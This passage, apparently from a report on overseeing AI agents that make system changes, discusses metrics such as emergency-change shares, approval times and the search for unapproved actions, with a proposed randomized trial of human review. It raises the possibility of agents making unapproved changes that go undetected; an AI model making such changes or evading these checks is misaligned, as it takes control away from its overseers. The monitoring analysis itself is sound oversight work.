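None of these measures has an obvious target. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. A firm near 20% may have fragile old systems, or engineers who have learned that an emergency label gets a faster answer. Reading a sample of the requests would help distinguish the two.

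A low figure can also be a bad sign. If the typical approval time for a long migration falls to ten seconds, people have probably stopped reading. If the team finds no unapproved actions, it may be looking in the wrong logs. It can test this by making a few harmless, unapproved changes to a test copy and seeing whether anyone detects them. DORA also recommends tracking the share of changes that need manual approval at each level of risk, which would show whether the templates are increasingly being used for routine work or for riskier changes.

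These four measures concern the first hope, that agents make only approved changes. For the second, the company needs to compare the change fail rates of similar changes. If reviewed changes fail more often than standard ones, that may be only because reviewers get the harder changes, as with the major changes at financial firms.

A trial would show more clearly whether individual review prevents failures. The company could send a random half of the changes that qualify for a template to a reviewer anyway. Suppose that 1.6% of changes fail without individual review, which is the overall rate the FCA found, and that the company wants to know whether review halves this rate. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it would need about 2,900 changes in each group. At 170 standard changes a day, the trial would last about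 five weeks and require eight and a half hours of review a day. A human team that makes ten such changes a week would need more than eleven years.
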